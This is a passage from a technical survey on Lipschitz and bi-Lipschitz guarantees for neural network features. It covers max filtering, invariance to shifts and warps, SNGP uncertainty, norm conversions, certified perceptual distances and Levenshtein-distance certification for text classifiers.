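Each inner product changes by at most ‖z‖‖w‖ when noise w arrives, so their maximum does too. Each feature is therefore 1-Lipschitz if its template has length 1. The computational cost depends on the group. *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (2022) points out that a max filter is as hard to compute as the orbit distance itself, because

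d(x, y)² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 max over g of ⟨x, gy⟩.

For a finite group acting on d numbers, almost any choice of 2d templates gives distinct orbits different features. For a 32 by 32 colour image, that means 6,144 templates.

Separating inputs doesn't always give a lower Lipschitz bound. The function x³ has a different value at every x, but it maps 0 and 0.01 to points only 0.000001 apart, and the ratio of output distance to input distance shrinks to zero as the inputs approach the origin. The original max filtering paper left open whether its features could fail in this way. Balan and Tsoukanis (2023) proved in *G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* that they can't if the group is finite. They also covered a wider family of features, made by sorting the values ⟨x, gz⟩ and keeping those at chosen positions in the ranking instead of only the largest.

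Tsoukanis (2026), in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*, gives a more general version. For finite groups, it applies to every invariant map that is continuous, consists of finitely many linear pieces, and scales with its input, including invariant ReLU networks without bias terms. If such a map separates all orbits, it is bi-Lipschitz. A map with finitely many linear pieces can't flatten gradually as x³ does. But the proof gives no estimate of a, so the lower bound may be too small to be useful.

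The value of a also matters for any model that uses the features. Balan and Tsoukanis show that every invariant function with Lipschitz constant K can be written as T(Φ(x)), where T has a Lipschitz constant of at most K/a. If a = 0.01, T may need a constant as large as 100K. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) uses the same factorisation to study how efficiently models with bi-Lipschitz features can approximate invariant functions.

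### Why a bi-Lipschitz invariant cannot be smooth everywhere

A feature of a real number x that ignores its sign takes the same value at x and −x. If the feature is differentiable at 0, its slope there must be zero, so near 0 it shrinks distances by arbitrarily large factors, as x² does. The feature |x| has a corner at 0 and preserves the distance between orbits {x, −x} exactly.

Cahill and colleagues extend this argument to other groups. Suppose a transformation in G other than the identity leaves x fixed. Any invariant Φ that is differentiable at x then has a zero derivative in some direction, and if G is finite, Φ has no positive lower constant. For example, a blank image is unchanged by every shift, and a striped image is unchanged by a shift of one stripe period, so a shift-invariant representation that is bi-Lipschitz in orbit distance can't be differentiable at either image.

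Every transformation in these groups fixes the zero signal, so an exactly invariant network with smooth activations always fails the lower bound near zero. The bispectrum fails it too, because multiplying a signal by 0.01 multiplies its bispectrum by 0.000001, which leaves quiet signals with nearly indistinguishable bispectra. The bispectrum therefore lacks a global lower bound as well as a global upper one.

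Rescaling can give some smooth invariants both an upper and a lower bound. If a sensor can't distinguish a signal x from −x, the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the products of all pairs of entries of x, is the same for both. Cahill and colleagues show that on signals of length 1 it multiplies orbit distances by between 1 and √2. Dividing xxᵀ by ‖x‖ extends these bounds to all signals, and no other representation in a Euclidean space has a distortion below √2. For a finite group G, however, this method works only if every transformation except the identity changes every nonzero signal. This excludes shifts, because they leave uniform nonzero images unchanged.

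### How small the distortion can be

The general guarantees are very weak. According to *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025), the best known upper limit on the smallest possible distortion, for a finite group of |G| transformations, is

4e^(3/2) |G|^(5/2) √(ln(e|G|)).

A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 shifts with wrap-around, so this limit is about 1.7 billion. The true value may be far smaller.

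Researchers know the exact minimum distortion for only a few kinds of group. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory*, studied three: rotations of the plane, a change of overall sign, and groups generated by reflections, which include the group of all reorderings of a list. Max filters alone usually don't reach the minimum, but the paper proves that applying a suitable linear map to their outputs brings the distortion as close to it as desired in all three cases. Rotations and sign changes may need very many templates.

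For example, the linear map helps when the group reorders three numbers. With templates (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the max filters of (2, 5, 1) are 5 (the largest entry), 7 (the sum of the two largest) and 8 (the sum of all three). This max filter bank has a distortion of about 4.05. The linear map keeps the first output and subtracts each output from the next, which gives 5, 2 and 1, the original list in decreasing order. Sorting preserves orbit distances exactly, so its distortion is 1.

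Tsoukanis calculated the distortion of random max filters for reflection groups as the number of templates grows. The first two rows of the table use that result for 100 entries, and the last row gives the lowest distortion that any choice of templates can approach.

| Change to ignore | Smallest possible distortion | Max filters alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of each entry separately | 1 | 13.3 |
| Order of the entries | 1 | At most 810 |
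| One overall sign | 1.41 | 1.66 |

When each entry's sign can flip independently, a max filter computes a weighted sum of the absolute values |xᵢ|, with positive weights. If every |xᵢ| grows, every feature grows. If one grows while another shrinks by the same amount, the effects partly cancel and the features barely change. With d entries, the distortion grows in proportion to √d for sign flips and d^(3/2) for reorderings. The right linear map removes this imbalance, but adding more random templates doesn't.

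For groups that permute coordinates, *Tropical Invariants for Permutation Group Actions* (2025) gives an explicit bi-Lipschitz construction as an alternative to random templates, though it may need many features.

Cahill, Iverson and Mixon asked whether any translation-invariant representation of signals of unlimited length is bi-Lipschitz in orbit distance, meaning that its distortion is finite, and left the question open. They showed only that the distortion must be at least 1.3. If a representation is fully translation invariant and nonexpansive, as Mallat required, its lower constant is therefore at most about 0.77, and could be zero.

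### Networks that ignore changes that matter

A small Lipschitz constant prevents small changes in the input from changing a network's output too much, but the network can still fail by giving the same output for images with different content.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with invertible networks, whose outputs fully determine the input. The classifier used only some of the outputs as class scores. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a classifier with 1,000 scores would leave 149,528 outputs unused. Jacobsen and colleagues combined one image's scores with another's unused outputs and ran the network backwards. The results looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first.

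The complete outputs of such a network retain all the information in its input, so the information missing from the scores was still in the features. Jacobsen and colleagues attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to classify the training images but not for using all of it. They proposed a loss that penalizes information about the class in the unused outputs.

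Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that training for robustness can make the problem worse. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST to resemble a different digit, while limiting the change to each pixel, and asked people to label the results. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an automated method changed the label that people gave in 21% of cases with a limit of 0.3, and in 37% with a limit of 0.4. When the researchers altered the digits by hand, the figure at 0.4 was 88%.

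A classifier certified at radius 0.4 around the original digit must give all these altered images the original label. When people now see a different digit, the certificate guarantees a mistake. So a larger certified radius is an improvement only up to the distance at which the correct label changes.

These experiments limited the change to each pixel, not the Euclidean length of the whole change. On a 28 by 28 image, changing every pixel by 0.4 gives a length of 11.2, far more than the radius of 0.14 common in tests on colour photographs. For most CIFAR-10 images, the distance to the nearest image of another class is also many times that radius, although an edit designed to change the content could be shorter. Excessive invariance is therefore a much more serious concern for large certified radii than for those that 1-Lipschitz networks usually reach.

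### Distance-preserving features for uncertainty

A lower bound can also help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs. If an image of a house number has the same features as a training image of a cat, later layers can't distinguish the two. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP to prevent this. Its final layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples, so the earlier layers need to keep that distance meaningful.

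SNGP uses residual blocks x + f(x) and limits the spectral norms of the weights in f. If f has Lipschitz constant α < 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs, so

(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + f(x) − x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

The bounds multiply from block to block. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink one distance to about a thousandth of its original size and stretch another by a factor of 58, a distortion of about 59,000. The theory therefore allows the features to collapse almost completely, though not entirely.

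SNGP worked well in Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the networks' uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. SNGP scored 0.99, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary network and 0.96 for an ensemble of networks. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, SNGP scored 0.91 and the ordinary network scored 0.84.

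In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021), Smith, van Amersfoort and colleagues questioned the explanation for such results. They showed that the two-sided bound depends on conditions that the networks in use don't meet. They also described a way to search for pairs of images whose distance a network doesn't preserve. They proposed instead that, under mild conditions, limiting the spectral norms preserves distances between the low-frequency parts of images (their broad shapes and colours), but not necessarily between their fine details.

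*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods, including SNGP, that estimate uncertainty from one pass through a network. The methods detected unfamiliar data well and also worked for image segmentation. But when the images changed gradually, for instance through increasing corruption, the uncertainty estimates poorly predicted how often the networks were wrong.

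## Is Euclidean distance the right measure of a change in the input?

All the bounds so far measure a disturbance w by its Euclidean length, ‖w‖. This suits random sensor noise. It is much less suitable for small movements, changes of lighting and edits to text, which can change an input by a large Euclidean distance while hardly altering its content.

### Why Euclidean distance is the usual choice

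The Gaussian noise used so far, also called white noise, has a probability density that depends only on its Euclidean length. Suppose a system receives a noisy image and must decide which of two equally likely images, x or x′, it came from. The best rule is to choose the one closer in Euclidean distance, and its error rate is G(−‖x − x′‖/(2σ)), where G is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, the error rate is 31% for images 0.1 apart and 0.13% for images 0.6 apart. For white noise, Euclidean distance therefore determines how hard two inputs are to tell apart.

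Orthogonal transforms preserve Euclidean distance, so a representation has the same Lipschitz constant whether its input is a list of pixels or their Fourier coefficients. They don't generally preserve the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest entry. For example, a black 32 by 32 image with a single white pixel has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, but its Fourier coefficients, scaled to preserve Euclidean length, all have modulus 1/32.

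In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm. The product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network. This is also true in the ℓ∞ norm, where the constants of linear layers are easier to compute. But the only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every vector are those that reorder entries and change their signs. The Euclidean norm is preserved by all orthogonal matrices, which form a continuous family, so many more norm-preserving layers are available in training.

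### The distance caused by a one-pixel shift

Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, with values alternating between 0 and 1. Shifting it sideways by one pixel, with wrap-around, changes every pixel by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √1,024 = 32, the largest possible for pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes the image by about 3.2, and replacing every pixel with 0.5 grey changes it by 16.

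If L = 1, the bound allows the features to move by 32 after the shift, ten times as far as it allows after the noise. The features may move much less, and the Fourier modulus doesn't change, but the Euclidean bound can't show this.

The distance after a one-pixel shift depends on how fine and how sharp the pattern is. The table gives this distance for stripes and for a smooth wave whose brightness varies between 0 and 1.

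| Pixels per period | Distance for sharp stripes | Distance for a smooth wave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 16 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 8 | 2.2 |

Doubling the period roughly halves the distance for the wave but only divides it by √2 for the stripes. It halves the number of stripe edges, but each remaining edge still switches a whole column of pixels between 0 and 1.

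### Signals of limited resolution

The distances for the smooth wave follow from the Fourier transform. A shift by c multiplies the coefficient at frequency ω by e^(−icω), which changes it by at most |cω| times its modulus. If a signal has no frequencies above R, Plancherel's theorem gives

‖x_c − x‖ ≤ |c|R‖x‖.

For the wave with a period of 16 pixels, the frequency is 2π/16, or about 0.39, and the part that varies has a Euclidean length of 11.3. Their product bounds the distance for a one-pixel shift at 4.44, very close to the true distance of 4.41.

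Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, extend this kind of bound to general warps. They consider signals of resolution s, which are sums of copies of one bump, scaled to width s and placed on a grid with spacing s. Let ‖τ‖∞ be the largest displacement in the warp. If it is at most s, then every representation with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ CL(‖τ‖∞/s)‖x‖.

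The constant C doesn't depend on the representation, the warp or s, but the theorem doesn't give its value. The warp doesn't have to be smooth, so the result covers random jitter in each pixel's position.

The proof first bounds how much the signal changes. A displacement τ changes the signal's value at a point by at most a constant times ‖τ‖∞, the largest displacement, times the signal's steepest slope nearby. A signal of resolution s can't have slopes much steeper than its size divided by s, so the bound on its change is proportional to ‖τ‖∞/s. The Lipschitz bound then limits the change in the features.

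If the finest details are about 10 pixels across, a one-pixel displacement gives a ratio of 0.1. For the one-pixel stripes, the ratio is 1, so the bound allows a change comparable to ‖x‖.

For displacements larger than s, the bound grows as (‖τ‖∞/s)^(d/2), where d is 1 for sounds and 2 for images, because an irregular warp can copy one point of the signal over a wide region. If it spreads a spike one sample wide into a plateau 100 samples wide, the signal's Euclidean length grows about tenfold.

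Nicola and Trapasso also show that the scattering transform can't improve on the rate ‖τ‖∞/s for irregular warps. They take a tent-shaped signal and displace neighbouring short intervals in opposite directions. This adds a fine zigzag, which passes through different wavelets from the tent, so the features change by an amount comparable to the change in the signal.

For smoother warps, the design of the representation can help. *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity* (Nicola and Trapasso, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A representation "inherits" one kind from the regularity of the signal, while the other, "structural" stability, comes from the representation's design. Any Lipschitz map has the inherited kind. Mallat's deformation bound is structural, and the paper extends it to warps with more than one derivative but less than two.

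Small displacements alone don't guarantee structural stability. If a signal and its warp are both repeatedly compressed by a factor of two, the displacement shrinks to zero but the local stretching stays the same, and their scattering features still differ by at least a fixed amount at every step. Whether the expected bound holds for warps with exactly one derivative remains open.

### Smoothing the input first

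Most photographs contain sharp edges, but a system can blur an image before computing its features. Let S be a filter that removes all frequencies above R and amplifies none of the others. Applying Φ after S still gives a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Since blurring a shifted image gives the same result as shifting the blurred image,

‖Φ(Sx_c) − Φ(Sx)‖ ≤ L‖(Sx)_c − Sx‖ ≤ L|c|R‖Sx‖.

Smoothing therefore makes any nonexpansive map stable to small shifts. The argument extends to smooth warps, for which blurring before or after the warp gives nearly the same result.

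It does not extend to irregular warps. Nicola and Trapasso prove their bound for a signal reduced to resolution s before it is warped, but a real system receives an image that is already warped. Suppose a warp gives each dark pixel in the one-pixel stripes the value of a white neighbour and leaves the white pixels in place. The whole image becomes white, although no displacement exceeds one pixel. Heavy blurring turns the original into uniform grey and leaves the warped image white, so the Euclidean distance between them is still 16.

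Blurring also removes detail. If each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its two horizontal neighbours, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼, one-pixel stripes turn into uniform grey. Shifting them then changes nothing, but the system can no longer distinguish the stripes from a plain grey image. Stripes two pixels wide keep half their contrast, and the distance for a one-pixel shift falls from 22.6 to 11.3. The scattering transform keeps more information because it takes the modulus of the fine detail before averaging.

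A representation can also be designed to ignore a particular change, however large its Euclidean size. In *Riesz feature representation*, Barisin, Angulo and colleagues (2024) replaced the wavelets of a scattering network with filters that have no preferred scale. They cropped each image to the digit it contained and averaged the features over all positions. After training on digits of one size, a simple classifier was 93.9% to 95.7% accurate on digits between 0.7 and 5.7 times that size. The accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 99.3% at the original size to 36.8% at twice the size and 14.5% at four times.

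### Noise that is not white

Noise in neighbouring pixels is often related. For instance, a flickering lamp brightens or darkens a whole image at once. The covariance matrix Σ describes such noise. Its diagonal contains the variance of each entry, and the other entries show how strongly pairs of entries vary together. For noise with mean zero, the average squared length is the sum of the variances, or trace of Σ, so

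E‖Φ(x + w) − Φ(x)‖² ≤ L² tr Σ.

The trace ignores how entries vary together, although this can greatly affect the features. Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) again, and let both noise entries have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The mean-square change in the features is (50 + 40ρ)σ²:

| Relation between the two noise entries | Mean-square change | Bound from the trace |
|---|---|---|
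| Always equal | 90σ² | 90σ² |
| Independent | 50σ² | 90σ² |
| Always opposite | 10σ² | 90σ² |

Correlation matters even more for a single feature of a large image. The sum of all the pixels in a 32 by 32 greyscale image, divided by 32, is a 1-Lipschitz feature. White noise with σ = 0.1 gives it a standard deviation of 0.1. If a flickering lamp instead changes every pixel by the same random amount, also with standard deviation 0.1, the feature's standard deviation is 3.2, even though the trace of the noise covariance is 10.24 in both cases.

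The concentration bound for white noise also holds for correlated Gaussian noise if we replace σ² with the largest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of the noise in the direction where it varies most. This eigenvalue is 0.01 for the white noise and 10.24 for the lamp.

If Σ is known and invertible, ‖Σ^(−1/2)w‖ is a better measure of the noise, because disturbances of equal size in this norm are equally probable. The Lipschitz constant of a linear map A is then the spectral norm of AΣ^(1/2). For the matrix above with ρ = −0.9, this constant is 3.08σ. Multiplying the ordinary constant of 6.71 by the noise's largest standard deviation in any direction gives 9.25σ, three times as much.

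The gain comes from this noise being weak in the direction that A amplifies most. But an attacker can choose a disturbance in that direction, so the reweighted bound is less useful against deliberate changes.

### Converting between norms

Many attacks limit how much each pixel value can change, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. For an input with d numbers,

‖w‖∞ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √d ‖w‖∞.

The Euclidean length equals the upper limit when every entry changes by the same amount and the lower limit when only one entry changes. For a 32 by 32 colour image, √d is about 55.4. The table gives both measures for several changes to such an image.

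| Change | Largest change in one value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1/255 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 | About 0.4 | 5.54 |
| One-pixel stripes shifted by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 |

Changing every value by 8/255 is barely visible and has almost the same Euclidean length as turning one black pixel white. Both changes are far larger than the usual certified radius of 36/255. If every value changes by the same amount, that radius covers a change of at most 0.65 of a brightness step.

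Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee into a Euclidean one also loses a lot. If no change of up to 8/255 per value can alter the label, then no change with a Euclidean length of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can alter it either. But the ℓ∞ guarantee alone gives no larger Euclidean radius, because a longer change could be concentrated in a single value and exceed the limit there.

It is therefore better to compute a certificate directly in the norm that matters. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius for every ℓp norm as M/(2^(1/q)L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and L is the Lipschitz constant in that norm for both the input and the scores. For the ℓ∞ norm, the radius is M/(2L).

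### Learned perceptual distances

A perceptual distance compares two images by their neural network features instead of their pixels. DreamSim, a 2023 example, combines embeddings from three image encoders, including CLIP. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their combined embeddings. DreamSim's training data include people's judgments about which of two images looks more like a third.

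Perceptual distances computed by neural networks match human judgments better than pixel distances do, but an attacker can exploit those networks. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered images without visibly changing them, yet DreamSim placed them as far from the originals as images with different content. They also cite earlier work in which LPIPS, an older perceptual distance, was sensitive to a one-pixel shift. The remedy included anti-aliasing filters, a form of smoothing.

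Ghazanfari and colleagues then trained a 1-Lipschitz network, built from the SLL layers described earlier, to imitate DreamSim's embeddings. Let f(x) be its embedding of an image, scaled to length 1 in a way that keeps f 1-Lipschitz. The distance between x and z is 1 − f(x)·f(z). If noise w changes x, this distance changes by at most

‖f(x + w) − f(x)‖ ‖f(z)‖ ≤ ‖w‖.

The same argument certifies which of two images, x₀ or x₁, is closer to x. If the two distances differ by M, the answer can't change as long as

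‖w‖ < M/‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

For M = 0.1 and embeddings 0.5 apart, this certified radius is 0.2. The general margin formula would give only 0.05, because it allows for embeddings at opposite ends of the unit sphere, which are 2 apart.

To scale the embeddings, LipSim adds a fixed vector to each one and then shortens any longer than 1. An embedding that is still shorter than 1 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so LipSim abstains. This never happened on NIGHT, the dataset of human judgments that Ghazanfari and colleagues used.

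LipSim makes the output distance perceptual, but its guarantee still measures the input change in Euclidean pixel distance, so the guarantee for the shifted stripes is as weak as before. Measuring the input change with DreamSim instead could leave some invisible disturbances outside the guarantee, because an invisible disturbance can have a large DreamSim distance.

Randomised smoothing can also certify perceptual distances, but Ghazanfari and colleagues note that one such method relies on the triangle inequality, which these distances generally don't satisfy. For example, three embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours but 1 between the first and the last. The method has to use an approximate version of the inequality, which makes its bound very loose.

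### Edit distance for text

Inserting one letter into a text causes the same problem as shifting an image. Suppose a program represents each character by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Inserting a letter at the start moves every later character along by one place. If this changes the character at 100 positions, the Euclidean distance is √200, or about 14, for a single edit. The insertion also makes the text longer, so the two versions don't belong to the same Euclidean space.

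The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes a Lipschitz constant for convolutional text classifiers under this distance. The layers inside a network produce sequences of real vectors, so the paper uses the ERP distance, a version of edit distance that also applies to these sequences. The ERP distance is the smallest total size of the edits that turn one sequence into another. Inserting or deleting a vector has size equal to the vector's length, and replacing one has size equal to the distance between the old vector and the new one.

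Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant in the ERP distance:

- The first layer replaces characters with learned vectors. Its constant is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- In a convolution, each input vector affects as many outputs as the kernel has positions. The constant is the sum of the norms of the kernel's matrices, one for each position.
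- The next step adds up the vectors at all positions, which has a constant of 1.
- The final layer computes the scores. For the gap between two classes, its constant is the size of the difference between their weight vectors.

The product K of these constants limits how much one edit can change the gap between two scores. If the gap is M, the certified radius is M/K rounded down to a whole number of edits. With K = 1, the certified radius is two edits for a gap of 2.7 and zero for a gap of 0.9.

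On AG-News, a collection of news articles, the method certified 38.80% of the test articles against one edit and 13.93% against two. These figures are low. AG-News has four equally common topics, so a classifier that gave every article the same label would certify 25% against any number of edits.

The method's main advantage is speed, since it needs only one pass through the network. An earlier deterministic method handles only replacements and can need tens of thousands of passes for one text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that their method was between 10,000 and 10 million times faster than existing methods across four datasets. So far it applies to convolutional classifiers, not transformers.

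Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing one letter turns "now" into "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a rewording that keeps the meaning may take dozens of edits.
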